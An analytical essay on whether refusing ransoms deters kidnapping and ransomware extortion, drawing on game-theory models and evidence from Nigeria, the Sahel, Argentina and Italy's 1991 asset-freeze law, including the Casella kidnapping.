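# Do No-Concessions Policies and Ransom Bans Reduce Kidnapping and Extortion?

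## The policies and the problem they are meant to solve

Extortion means demanding something of value by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Kidnapping for ransom is an old form, and ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that criminals can make its owner pay, is a newer one. A concession is anything that a victim, a family or a government gives a threatener in return for dropping the threat, such as money, released prisoners or a change of policy. For decades governments have tried to make extortion unprofitable by refusing to make concessions or by stopping others from making them.

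In June 2026 kidnappers in north-eastern Nigeria seized Abba Bukar, a resident of Maiduguri, and held him for around four weeks. His father paid them about $1,500, which he raised by selling his son's house and belongings and borrowing money, according to *Kidnappers in Nigeria collected more than $5 million in ransoms* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Kehinde Giwa, an analyst at SBM Intelligence, a Lagos firm that tracks Nigerian kidnappings, told the AP that with every ransom "you are simply birthing another kidnapping incident". If Giwa is right, the payment that freed Bukar also helped to cause another kidnapping.

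SBM counted 7,825 people kidnapped in Nigeria between July 2025 and June 2026, 66% more than in the year before. That rise does not prove Giwa right, because kidnapping also spreads where the police rarely catch kidnappers, as the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins stresses in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (RAND Corporation, 2018). But most arguments for refusing to pay ransoms start from Giwa's premise.

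### The cost to later victims

When a decision harms people other than the one making it, economists call that harm a negative externality. *The Uneasy Case for a Ransom Tax* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2023) applies the idea to ransomware. A company under attack compares the ransom with the cost of restoring its systems and the revenue it would lose in the meantime, and pays if the ransom is cheaper. The payment also keeps the criminals in business and makes attacks on other companies more likely, but the company doesn't count that harm when deciding whether to pay.

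Paying a ransom can benefit one family while putting most of the added risk on others. Suppose, for illustration, that each ransom causes exactly one more kidnapping and that the kidnappers pick their next victim at random from 1,000 families. A family that pays gets its relative back and bears one thousandth of the new risk. If it refuses, it may lose its relative and gets only one thousandth of the benefit of preventing another kidnapping. All 1,000 families might prefer that nobody pay, yet each would still pay when its turn came. This is the case for a rule that binds everyone, because a family that refused out of conscience would be risking its relative for strangers who had promised nothing in return.

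Insurance reduces the problem a little. An insurer that covered 200 of the 1,000 families would bear a fifth of the harm that each ransom does, so it would have some reason to refuse to pay. Nieuwesteeg and Faure think that insurance pools are often too small for this to solve the problem, and they point out that uninsured organisations would benefit from the insurers' refusals without sharing the burden.

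Anja Shortland argues in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), an article for the political science site Good Authority, that the harm a ransom does depends on its size and how quickly it is offered. When a victim's representatives quickly offer a large sum, other kidnappers hear about it and raise their expectations. She blames a few unusually large ransoms in Somalia for an explosion of piracy that only a costly military intervention could stop. Most of the cost of an overpayment, she writes, falls on future victims and their insurers.

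For ransomware, Nieuwesteeg and Faure distinguish between tailored and scattered attacks. The criminals who broke into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, aimed at one target, so a refusal to pay would have left them with no return on their work. The REvil group's 2021 attack on the software supplier Kaseya spread to Kaseya's customers and then to their customers. With so many victims, one refusal barely reduces the criminals' revenue, and the victim who refuses suffers with almost no effect on them. A large share of the victims would have to refuse together to reduce that revenue substantially.

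The externality is a good reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't show that the rule has to be a prohibition. Nieuwesteeg and Faure prefer, with doubts, a tax on ransoms, which would make the payer bear some of the harm but still leave them free to pay. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* models a game in which several firms decide over many periods whether to pay. In that game, taxes and subsidies can work as long as the attackers do not adapt to them. If the attackers do adapt, prohibition may be the only remedy left. Dey and Lahiri, who model the same dilemma, warn that a legal ban may not always have the desired economic effects either.

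### Whom each policy binds

Public debate tends to treat "not paying ransom" as a single policy. In practice governments have used several, and they bind different people.

A no-concessions policy is a government's declared refusal to make concessions itself. The Obama administration restated the American version in its *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015), which rules out "ransom, prisoner releases, policy changes, or other acts of concession". Officials may still communicate with hostage-takers and help a family to do so, as the White House emphasized in its *Fact Sheet* (2015) on the directive. Such a policy need not forbid private payment, and Jenkins notes that the American one was never meant to stop families or employers from paying.

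An asset freeze is a court order that blocks the property of a victim and relatives so that nobody can use it for ransom. Italy's 1991 law made the freeze compulsory for the victim's spouse and for relatives living in the same household, and optional for other relatives. The Italian senator Fumagalli Carulli (1996) described the reasoning behind the law in a bill to amend it, *Nuove norme in tema di sequestro di persona con estorsione*, writing that an exchange cannot take place without the money.

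A ransom ban is a law that forbids or penalises payment by families, companies or public bodies. Colombia introduced a broad ban in 1993, but a high court soon struck it down, according to the security firm Recorded Future's *What is Old is New Again*. A narrower ban applies only to public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and local councils, and leaves private victims free to pay. It is easier to enforce because the government already supervises these bodies' accounts.

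Lawmakers can also penalise those who reimburse ransoms rather than the victims who pay them. Under the UK's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015*, an insurer commits an offence by reimbursing a ransom that it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, was paid in response to a terrorist demand. In its explanatory notes to the Act, the government argued that the expectation of reimbursement might make terrorist ransoms easier to pay. Insurers may still cover ransoms paid to ordinary criminals, so the measure is much narrower than the ban on selling kidnap insurance that Jenkins describes.

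| Policy | Who is bound | Who enforces it | Who can still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-concessions policy | The government that declares it | The same government | Families, employers, other governments |
| Asset freeze | The victim and relatives | Prosecutors and courts | Friends, employers, strangers, anyone with money out of the court's reach |
| Ban on all payment | Families, companies, public bodies | Police and criminal courts | Nobody lawfully; in practice, anyone who can pay in secret |
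| Ban on insurers' reimbursement | Insurers | Police and criminal courts | The family or company, from its own funds |
| Ban on payment by public bodies | Hospitals, schools, councils and the like | The government that oversees them | Private companies and individuals |

Every policy in the table leaves somebody who can pay, lawfully or not, and a kidnapper has an incentive to find that person. In recent Nigerian cases, families have raised ransoms from strangers on social media, and freezing the relatives' bank accounts would not stop those strangers from paying. *Nigeria's Kidnappers Exploit Online Public Empathy to Extract Higher Ransoms*, an article on allAfrica, describes captors who watch the appeals and adjust their demands. One family had reportedly bargained a demand of 30 million naira down to 5 million. According to social media reports, which are hard to verify, the demand then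 rose to between 15 and 50 million as the campaign drew attention.

Governments sometimes combine these tools for this reason. The headings of the Italian government's *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8* (1991) show that it included both an asset freeze and an article voiding insurance contracts. But the more completely a law blocks payment, the greater the burden on people whose relative is in danger, and the stronger their motive to hide the kidnapping from the police.

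### What the threatener wants

Withholding a reward can only deter someone who wanted that reward, so it matters what kind of extortion a policy is up against.

Most kidnappers want money, usually in modest sums. *Kidnap for Ransom*, a commentary on the insurance measure from the British defence institute RUSI, put most demands in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars and attributed only 2% of the world's kidnappings to terrorist groups. The case for refusing to pay is clearest with ordinary gangs, because guarding a captive costs money and carries risk, and without a ransom the gang gets nothing in return. But these gangs don't care who pays, so a government's promise to make no concessions matters little to them if they already planned to demand the money from the family.

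Hostage-taking for political ends is different because the captors can gain from it even when everyone refuses their demands. Jenkins lists some of these gains. Holding a foreigner brings publicity and raises a group's standing above that of its rivals. Hostages can serve as shields against bombing, and taking them can frighten off investors and missionaries. Some groups make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government. This last practice is a borderline case of extortion, since the captors have their own reason to inflict the harm, which no policy on concessions can remove.

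The two kinds mix in practice. Jenkins describes criminal gangs that sell captives to terrorist groups, and guerrillas who kidnap on the side to enrich themselves. In the Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara, armed groups have sought both cash and the release of prisoners since at least 1979, according to *Kidnapping for ransom in the Sahel*, published by Modern Ghana. Under a rule that applies only to "terrorist" ransoms, a family or an insurer therefore has to know whether terrorists are involved, which the captors may be hiding.

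Data extortionists want money, as ordinary kidnapping gangs do, but they threaten data rather than a captive. A company with good backups can restore its files cheaply and has little reason to buy them back, while a kidnap victim's family has no comparable precaution. Backups help less when criminals have copied the data and threaten to publish it, because the victim is then paying for a promise of silence. Attackers have no captive to guard or feed and can hit many victims at once, so each further attempt adds little expense. A fall in the payment rate, the share of threats that end in payment, may therefore hurt a ransomware group less than a kidnapping gang.

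### What refusal is for

Governments give three main reasons for refusing concessions, often together: to deter future threats, to keep money away from armed groups, and to prevent hostage-takers from controlling public decisions, such as who stays in prison.

Ransom money can matter a great deal even if the number of kidnappings never changes. According to Jenkins, the Tupamaros guerrillas in 1970s Uruguay needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrilla groups could raise that much or more with a single kidnapping. European countries paid an estimated $125 million to al-Qaeda and its affiliates between 2008 and 2014. This estimate is widely repeated, but the US Congressional Research Service traces it to one *New York Times* report, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable. In Nigeria, one faction of Boko Haram and its allies took about 7.0 billion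 of the 7.8 billion naira in SBM's latest count from just eight incidents, as the Abuja newspaper Leadership reported in *Nigeria* (2026). Stopping those eight payments would have reduced armed groups' income more than stopping all the other ransoms in the count.

The concern about public decisions is that kidnappers could dictate them, which has little to do with money. A government that frees convicted prisoners in exchange for hostages undoes the work of its own courts, and Jenkins asks who is running the country if the government changes policy under threat. Someone can oppose concessions for this reason and still expect that refusing them won't change what kidnappers do.

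The main question about these policies is whether they reduce the number of threats. A policy that fails at that can still deprive armed groups of money or protect the independence of the courts. It can also serve one aim at the expense of another. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas turned from officials to company executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government kept its decisions free from coercion while the guerrillas grew richer. Jenkins says the hard line may have caused the shift to executives, though rich corporations were a tempting target anyway.

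This kind of shift, in which threats move to other victims, places or methods without falling in total, is called displacement. It can make a policy look successful to anyone who counts only the people the policy was designed to protect.

The payment rate can mislead in a similar way, because it can fall while the number of payments rises. The professional association ISACA, in *The Downstream Effects of Cyberextortion*, gives a rate of 40% for ransomware in 2017. At that rate, 100 attacks produce 40 payments. If a ban cut the rate to 25% and attackers responded by launching 200 attacks, they would collect 50 payments, and twice as many organisations would have suffered an attack.

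Kidnapping counts are unreliable. RUSI estimated that as many as 70% of kidnappings go unrecorded because of fear of publicity. A law that makes payment a crime gives families another reason not to report a kidnapping, so part of any fall in recorded cases after a ban may be due to reduced reporting.

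## How refusing to pay is supposed to reduce threats

The argument for refusing to pay assumes that people who make threats weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. In symbols, a threat is worth making when

pR + V > c + qS

Here p is the payment rate and R is the ransom, so pR is the average sum paid per threat. V is whatever the threatener gains even if nobody pays, such as publicity. On the other side, c is the cost of the crime (guards, vehicles, a hiding place), q is the chance of capture, and S is the penalty, in the same units as the ransom.

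Suppose a gang gets a ransom of 100 from every family that pays. Its costs and expected penalty, c + qS, come to 30, and it wants only money, so V is 0. If 70% of families pay, a kidnapping brings in 70 on average and the gang makes a profit of 40. If a new law cuts the payment rate to 40%, the gang still makes an average profit of 10 and continues kidnapping. The law prevents no kidnappings, and the families who obey it give up their best chance of freeing a relative. Kidnapping becomes unprofitable only when the payment rate falls below 30%. At 25%, the gang would lose an average of 5 on each kidnapping.

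Now suppose publicity is worth 35 to the gang. The gang would gain 5 even if nobody paid, so refusing to pay can't deter it. Higher costs, a greater chance of capture or a heavier penalty could still deter it.

The size of the ransom matters as much as the payment rate. If the gang switches to richer victims who pay 200, a payment rate of 25% brings in an average of 50 and the crime is profitable again. If negotiators instead hold ransoms down to 40, a payment rate of 70% brings in an average of only 28, and the gang gives up even though most families still pay. This is why some insurers try to limit ransoms rather than forbid them.

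When the payment rate falls, a single gang either keeps kidnapping or stops. Real offenders have different costs, so their combined response is gradual. For example, there might be 100 gangs whose costs and expected penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each gang kidnaps one person a year if that is profitable, and the ransom is still 100.

| Payment rate | Gangs that kidnap | Ransoms paid | Total ransom money |
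|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 49 | 4,900 |
| 40% | 40 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 25% | 25 | about 6 | 625 |

Every cut in the payment rate now stops some gangs from kidnapping. Total ransom income falls faster than the number of kidnappings, because fewer gangs are active and a smaller share of their victims pay. A policy could therefore do more to reduce gangs' income than to protect people.

How much kidnapping falls depends on how many gangs are close to giving up. Cutting the payment rate from 70% to 40% would hardly reduce kidnapping if most gangs had costs near 10, but would stop nearly all of it if most had costs near 50. Mass data extortion, where each attempt costs very little, is closer to the first case.

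### Selten's kidnapping game

The formula takes the ransom and the payment rate as given. In *A simple game model of kidnapping*, the German economist Selten (1976) tried to explain what determines them. He first asked why a family should believe a kidnapper's threat to kill the hostage, when carrying it out after they refuse to pay earns the kidnapper nothing.

Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, set out Selten's game and then extend it. It has two players, a kidnapper and the hostage's family, and runs as follows:

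1. The kidnapper decides whether to kidnap. If he does, he demands a sum D.
2. The family offers a sum C, somewhere between nothing and D.
3. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger. The probability is a(1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how dangerous he is.
4. If he stays calm, he chooses between releasing the hostage for C and killing the hostage anyway.
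5. The police catch him with probability q. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back and he suffers a penalty X. The penalty for a killing is at least as heavy.

Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last decision. A calm kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing the hostage would lose him the ransom and leave him worse off whether or not the police caught him. The family pays only because he might not stay calm. If that risk, a, were zero, the family could safely offer nothing.

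Suppose a = 0.25, the hostage's death is as bad for the family as losing 500, and the police catch one kidnapper in five. The family will then pay any demand up to 125 in full. If the kidnapper demands 150, it offers only 87.5 and accepts about a one in ten chance that he kills the hostage. If he demands more than about 208, it offers nothing, because full payment would cost too much and a partial offer would do little to calm him. The kidnapper therefore demands 125, and the family pays it.

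On average he keeps 100, because the police recover one ransom in five. Kidnapping is therefore worthwhile if his expected penalty, qX, is below 100. In general, with W for the family's loss if the hostage dies, he kidnaps when

aW/(1 + a) > qX

In this game, better policing raises the ransom demand, because the family is more likely to get its money back and will pay more. If the police catch half of all kidnappers, the demand rises from 125 to 200. The kidnapper still keeps 100 on average, so policing deters him only through the penalty.

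Selten's game has no government, but an asset freeze is easy to add. Suppose that the police catch one kidnapper in five, the penalty X is 100, and the freeze leaves the family able to raise only 20. A kidnapper who knows this expects to keep 16 on average, against an expected penalty of 20, so he doesn't kidnap anyone. If borrowing from friends lets the family raise 40 instead, he expects to keep 32 and goes ahead with the kidnapping.

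The worst case is a kidnapper who doesn't know about the freeze or doesn't believe in it. He demands 125 as before, the family can offer only 20, and the chance that he kills the hostage rises from zero to 21%. So the same freeze could prevent a kidnapping or endanger a hostage, depending on what the kidnapper believed beforehand. *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019) similarly concludes from the economic literature that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may lead to more deaths and affect how long captivity lasts.

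Iqbal and colleagues change one of Selten's assumptions by letting the chance of capture depend on whether the hostage lives. As long as the police are more likely to catch a kidnapper who kills, releasing the hostage remains his best choice. If they are more likely to catch one who releases the hostage, perhaps because a freed hostage can identify him, killing may become rational. A small ransom makes this more likely, since the ransom is the kidnapper's main reason for letting the hostage go. A state that restricts payment therefore especially needs marginal deterrence, an extra penalty that gives an offender a reason not to commit a worse crime.

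### Promises that are hard to keep

The family in Selten's game deals with only one kidnapping, whereas a government has to consider future kidnappings and can announce a policy in advance. The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit beforehand to refusing negotiation.

*Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes a game in which the government moves first by deciding how much to spend on security. More spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain from it. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a successful attack followed by concessions, or a successful attack followed by refusal.

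A policy of refusing can fail to deter attacks because the government doesn't know in advance whom the terrorists will seize. Suppose that, for most hostages, the government rates the grief and political damage from refusing to bargain at 40 and the harm from conceding at 60. It would refuse. But suppose that one attack in five captures hostages whose deaths it would rate at 90, such as a minister or a busload of children. It would then rather concede. If a concession is worth 200 to the terrorists and their losses from attacking, including the expected penalty, come to 30, a one-in-five chance of a concession is worth 40 to them, so they attack even though the government refuses in four cases out of five.

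Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand may no longer be the best one to follow once someone is held. Promising not to pay does no harm before a kidnapping and may prevent one. But once someone has been taken, the promise has already failed to prevent that kidnapping, and keeping it may lead to the hostage's death. Hostage-takers can work this out too, so they have reason to doubt the promise from the start.

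Governments that had promised to refuse have given way under pressure. Sandler and Arce cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for the release of three Americans in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. According to *No concessions to terrorists*, a University of New Brunswick thesis on American policy between 1973 and 1991, pressure from the media and victims' families made the policy untenable in practice. In 2013 the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorist groups. Germany, France and Italy paid millions shortly afterwards, as Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) note in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*.

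Reputation can make a promise to refuse believable. Suppose that conceding today would spare a government a loss of 50 but lead to two more hostage-takings, each causing it a loss of 40. A government that counts those later losses in full will refuse, because 80 is more than 50. A president who expects to leave office soon, and so counts only half of the later losses, will concede, because 40 is less than 50.

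Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), in *Negotiating with terrorists*, identify two conditions under which a no-negotiation policy can succeed in Lapan and Sandler's analysis. Hostage-takers must be unsure what kind of government they face, and they must need negotiations in order to gain anything. When they are unsure, each refusal makes it seem more likely that the government never gives in, while a single concession shows that it sometimes does. Even a government that would privately prefer to concede therefore has a reason to refuse.

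However, the government's own uncertainty does harm. Because the government can't foresee who will be captured, it makes a promise it may later regret.

Reputation also matters less as fewer hostage-takings remain. If both sides knew which hostage-taking would be the last, the government would concede in that one because it would have no reputation left to protect. Refusing in the one before would then deter nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier case, back to the first. Game theorists call this kind of puzzle the chain store paradox, after Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, reprinted in 1988. In practice nobody knows which hostage-taking will be the last, so reputation matters more than the puzzle suggests.

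Most families face a kidnapper only once, so unlike a government, they gain nothing from a reputation for refusing to pay. This strengthens the case for a law that bans every family from paying. Sandler and Arce similarly argue that governments would need something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment to stop them from breaking a promise not to concede.

Even under such laws, a prosecutor who must freeze a family's accounts or a judge who must punish parents for saving their child faces the same temptation to make an exception. If kidnappers expect exceptions, the law will deter them less.

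### What has to hold

Refusing to pay reduces the total number of threats only if four conditions hold. The people who might pay must comply with the policy or ban. Those making threats must know about the refusal and believe it. They must want the payment or concession being refused. They must also be unable to move profitably to other victims, places or crimes.

In the single-gang example, compliance has to be high to make a difference. With 70% of families paying at first, the gang stops only if the rate falls below 30%, so more than four in seven of the families who would have paid must obey the law. If only half of them obey, the rate falls to 35%, and the gang continues while the law-abiding families suffer. With the mixture of gangs in the table, the same compliance would halve the number of kidnappings. The harm from partial compliance therefore depends on how much gangs differ.

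Kidnappers respond to the payment rate they expect, which may be far from the real one. Jenkins argues that many may not know American policy or may not believe it, partly because they have seen so many exceptions: families and companies pay, other governments make concessions for American hostages, and the United States exchanges prisoners in wartime. Even a rescue may not convince them. According to RAND's early research, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that the rescue story was a cover for a secret payment.

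Ordinary citizens are unsure of the policy too. Mertes and colleagues asked 301 Americans how strongly they agreed that their government's policy was never to concede to terrorists. The average answer was 5.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement. Kidnappers have more reason to find out, but they probably give more weight to what other kidnappers tell them than to official statements. A ban that many families ignore may still deter gangs until they discover that families are paying.

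Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997) point out in *On the Rationality of Kidnaps, Blackguards, and Hostages* that a commitment to refuse will not always deter political hostage-takers, because they can gain publicity or martyrdom without any concession. Sandler and Arce add that a fanatical group may attack even if it fully believes the government's promise to refuse, because it can gain even when the attack or negotiations fail. Refusal may even increase V, the value of the act without payment, if it prolongs a crisis that keeps the group in the news.

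Displacement can defeat a policy that meets the other conditions. Suppose a ban reduces a gang's expected profit from kidnapping local business owners from 40 to minus 5. If the gang could make 10 by kidnapping foreign aid workers, it would switch to them. The ban would have cut the gang's profit by 30 without preventing a kidnapping. The guerrillas in Argentina who moved from officials to executives may have reasoned this way.

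People who make threats can also change their methods. After airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, terrorists shifted from hijacking aircraft to kidnapping, according to Sandler and Arce. The detectors made hijacking harder without changing the reward, but a smaller reward could prompt the same kind of switch.

One government's refusal is less certain to push attacks into other countries. Arin and colleagues note that terrorists might move to a country with a softer government, or might attack less everywhere because they conclude that other governments have also become tougher. Their data showed no clear effect either way.

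### What would count as evidence

Convincing evidence for a policy would be a fall in total kidnappings, including those of people it does not cover. The fall should begin after kidnappers have had time to learn about the policy, and it should not appear in similar places without the policy. Evidence that the payment rate had also fallen would help, because if it had not, something else probably caused the fall in kidnappings. Few countries can provide such evidence.

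The small number of cases is one obstacle to measuring a policy's effect. If a country has four political kidnappings a year on average, and they occur independently, about one year in four will have two or fewer by chance. A no-concessions policy introduced just before such a year could appear to have halved kidnapping even if it had no effect.

Arin and colleagues pooled 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries from 1978 to 2005. They combined the numbers of events, deaths and hostages into an index of terror, and estimated that a 1% rise in the share of events in which governments negotiated was associated with a rise of about 0.72% in the index. This supports the case for refusal, but the effect was only about half as large when they counted just the negotiations in which terrorists won something. If concessions attract hostage-takers by rewarding them, one would expect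 a larger effect in those cases. They speculate that negotiating at all gives terrorists hope. When they looked at single countries month by month, negotiations preceded more terror in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

Events were rare even in this large dataset. The countries averaged 0.41 events a year, and only 603 of the 3,500 country-years had any. A year without events has no negotiation rate, so the main analysis excludes it. The estimate would therefore omit any year in which a government's reputation prevented every attack, which is the policy's intended effect.

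The evidence from case studies is similarly unbalanced. Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it, though he admits his support for this view is weak. Observers can see a kidnapping that follows a ransom, but not one that a gang decided against.

Mertes and colleagues write that it is hard to tell how many governments have adopted a no-concessions policy and even harder to tell how many follow it. If researchers count a country that pays in secret as one that refuses, they may wrongly conclude that refusal doesn't work.

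Another problem is that legislators tend to act after an alarming run of cases. Suppose a country has about 10 kidnappings in most years and then 25 in one year. Parliament passes a ban, and the next year there are 12. The number would probably have fallen anyway, because an exceptional year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

Kidnappings are sometimes already falling when a ban takes effect. If they fall by a fifth every year, a country with 100 in the first year will have 80 in the second and 64 in the third. If a ban then has no effect, there will be about 51 in the fourth year and 41 in the fifth. Someone who compared the average before the ban, 81, with the average after it, 46, would credit the ban with a large reduction. To test the ban fairly, they would have to check whether the decline became steeper.

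Governments often introduce tougher policing or longer sentences together with restrictions on payment. The gang in the earlier example demands a ransom of 100, is paid 70% of the time, and faces costs and expected penalties of 30. Cutting the payment rate to 40% would not stop it, and neither would better policing that raised its costs and expected penalties to 45. Both together would, since the gang would then expect to gain 40 and lose 45. There is no correct way to divide the credit for that result between the two measures. Jenkins believes that catching and punishing kidnappers matters most. If that is right, a study that left out policing could easily attribute the effect of policing to a refusal to pay.

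Finally, a ban can make families less likely to report kidnappings, which may look like a drop in kidnapping itself. Suppose kidnappers seize 100 people in the year before a ban and 100 in the year after. If families report 60 cases before the ban and only 42 after, the official figures will show a 30% fall. Cases that are hard to hide, such as the kidnapping of a diplomat or one that ends in a death, offer a partial check. But counting deaths could mislead, because a ban that prevented some kidnappings could also make the remaining ones more deadly.

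## Blocking the family's money: Italy's 1991 asset freeze

In 1991 the Italian Parliament tried to stop kidnapping for ransom by making asset freezes compulsory. Kidnapping all but disappeared over the following decade. Supporters of the law gave it much of the credit, but kidnappings had already fallen steeply before 1991, and the freeze coincided with tougher policing and harsher prison rules.

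### What the law did

The Italian government issued the measure as an emergency decree on 15 January 1991, and Parliament converted it into Law 82 on 15 March. In every investigation of a kidnapping for ransom, the prosecutor must request a freeze and a judge must order it. The freeze covers the property of the victim, the victim's spouse, and any relatives or in-laws who live with them. A judge may also freeze anyone else's property if there is good reason to think it could go towards the ransom.

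The family can keep using its property and running its business. A judge can let it sell or spend frozen assets in case of need, or for family, professional or business reasons. A freeze order lasts up to a year, but the judge can renew it. It ends when the kidnapping ends.

Because families whose assets are frozen can still try to borrow, the law also discourages others from lending to them. Any contract whose purpose is to get a ransom to kidnappers is void, so a friend who lent a mother money to free her son couldn't sue to recover it. The friend could also be prosecuted for helping to get the ransom to the kidnappers, but the mother could not, because the law exempts people who act for a close relative.

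An Italian who insures against a ransom in Italy, even with a foreign insurer, faces one to three years in prison, and the policy is void. Anyone who knows about a kidnapping and fails to report it faces up to three years, but close relatives are exempt.

The law does allow some ransoms. A prosecutor can ask a judge to authorise a controlled payment if it would help to gather important evidence or to identify or catch the kidnappers, and can delay arrests for the same purpose. The decree also created joint kidnapping units of the state police, the Carabinieri (a military police force) and the Guardia di Finanza (the financial police). It offered a further sentence cut of up to a third to accomplices who broke with their gang and gave exceptional help, and introduced protection for people who cooperated with the courts. These measures could have reduced kidnapping even without the freeze.

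Some magistrates had already frozen assets at their own discretion before 1991. Italy's constitutional court wrote in *Ordinanza 7/1994* that one of the decree's main aims was to end these differences in practice between magistrates. The decree made the freeze on a victim's property automatic, so judges no longer had to justify it case by case. A comparison of the years before and after 1991 therefore measures the effect of making freezes universal, which may be smaller than the effect of introducing them.

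### Most of the decline came first

Barbieri and Mete (2021) give the fullest count of Italian kidnappings in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, which concentrates on the Calabrian mafia. They started with Interior Ministry records from 1972 onwards, which give the place, date, length and outcome of each kidnapping and the number of arrests. They then used Luigi Casalunga's short accounts of every case from 1973 to 2006 to work out what kind of gang was responsible. Two criminological studies and a 1998 report by the parliamentary Antimafia Commission supplied further figures, including those for 1968 to 1971.

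Barbieri and Mete counted 688 kidnappings for ransom between 1968 and 2012. Of these, 511 took place between 1974 and 1984, or about 46 a year. Another 102 took place between 1985 and 1994, or about ten a year.

The law came into force partway through that second period, so the totals don't show what happened in 1991 itself. They do show that much of the decline came before the law, which limits how much it can have achieved. Even if all 102 kidnappings had taken place before 1991, the average for 1985 to 1990 would have been 17 a year, 63% below the earlier average. Some of them came after the law, so the actual fall before it was larger.

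The type of gang matters too. For the 654 cases from 1972 onwards, the breakdown is as follows.

| Gang and place | Kidnappings, 1972–2012 |
|---|---|
| Calabrian gangs outside Calabria | 326 |
| Gangs in Calabria, mostly local | 122 |
| Sardinian gangs in Sardinia | 98 |
| Sardinian gangs elsewhere in Italy | 35 |
| Other organised crime, such as the Sicilian mafia | 73 |

Calabrian gangs operating outside Calabria accounted for most of the rise and most of the fall in kidnappings. The other groups' yearly numbers changed much less. Lombardy, the region around Milan, had 162 kidnappings, more than Calabria or Sardinia. Explaining the national decline therefore mainly means explaining why Calabrian gangs largely stopped kidnapping people in the rest of Italy. Most of that change came before freezes were compulsory.

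### The Casella kidnapping

Calabrian kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in Pavia, near Milan, in January 1988. Magistrates could still choose at that time whether to freeze a family's assets. The kidnappers took Casella to the Aspromonte mountains in Calabria and demanded 8 billion lire (about 8 million in 2021 euros). They later lowered the demand to 1 billion, which the family paid through a representative that August. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and kept Casella.

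Vincenzo Calia, the magistrate in charge in Pavia, froze the relatives' bank accounts. He may have hoped to convince the kidnappers that the family had no money left, but they kept asking for more, first 2 billion lire, then 2.5 billion in September, and 5 billion by June 1989.

In the summer of 1989 Casella's mother, Angela Montagna, travelled to the Locride, the part of Calabria where investigators thought the gang was holding him. She appeared in chains in the main square of Locri, and the case became national news. The family tried and failed to make a second payment.

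Calia then decided to ambush the kidnappers at a ransom handover. A special police unit advised against it because the kidnappers controlled the mountains, and recommended paying the second instalment instead. The Carabinieri's special unit was willing to go ahead. On Christmas Eve its men drove to the meeting point in an armoured copy of the agreed car, with one officer at the wheel and another in the boot. They wounded and captured Giuseppe Strangio, a known mafia criminal.

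Calia had kept the plan secret from the police and sent them to search two nearby towns that night. They heard the gunfire and came anyway, so the Carabinieri, who had planned to free Casella immediately with Strangio's help, had to change their plan. Strangio sent messages from prison meant to keep Casella alive. On 30 January 1990, after 743 days, Casella freed himself from the stake that held him and reached a house.

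Barbieri and Mete suspect that other officials were negotiating secretly at the same time. Several people connected with the case described themselves as mediators, and Strangio's disclosures also suggested secret negotiations, but the researchers found no firm proof. Their account relies on Calia, who gave them the case files and helped write that part of the article.

The freeze and the secret mediation may have worked against each other. Barbieri and Mete write that families whose accounts a magistrate had frozen often felt betrayed and looked for other ways to pay or negotiate. Kidnappers had a reason to keep waiting as long as somebody else might produce the money. Casella got away five weeks after the ambush, so the armed action seems more likely than the freeze to have helped him, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

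### Why the gangs might have stopped

A compulsory freeze could have persuaded the last gangs to give up even if it did not contribute to the earlier decline. In *Nuove norme in materia di sequestro di persona a scopo di estorsione*, a bill to amend the law, Carboni, Bonito and colleagues (2001) wrote that the freeze's deterrent effect was clear from the numbers. They wanted to keep the freeze but make it more flexible.

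Data from Sardinia give their claim some support. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) covers cases on the island in which the victim survived. Its percentages imply about 38 such victims in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s. Sardinia's kidnappings had not followed the national rise and collapse, and the largest drop in victims came in the 1990s, the decade of the law. But the same decade brought new police units and prison rules.

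The most familiar rival explanation for the decline in kidnappings is that gangs moved into the drug trade. According to several historians cited by Barbieri and Mete, Calabrian gangs invested ransoms in construction and public works contracts, then used the profits to enter international drug trafficking. The gangs increasingly specialised in drugs from the late 1970s, which fits the timing of the decline better than the freeze does.

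The Sicilian mafia had already moved from kidnapping to drugs without a compulsory asset freeze. In its 1998 report, the Antimafia Commission found that Sicilian mafiosi had kidnapped people in Lombardy in the early 1970s but soon put the proceeds into drugs, which brought in far more money, faster (reprinted in part in Mazzenzana, *Relazione sui sequestri di persona a scopo di estorsione*, 2017). Palermo prosecutors later alleged that the mafia boss Totò Riina planned to resume kidnapping in September 1992 to refill the organisation's funds. If they were right, the 1991 law did not deter him from planning it.

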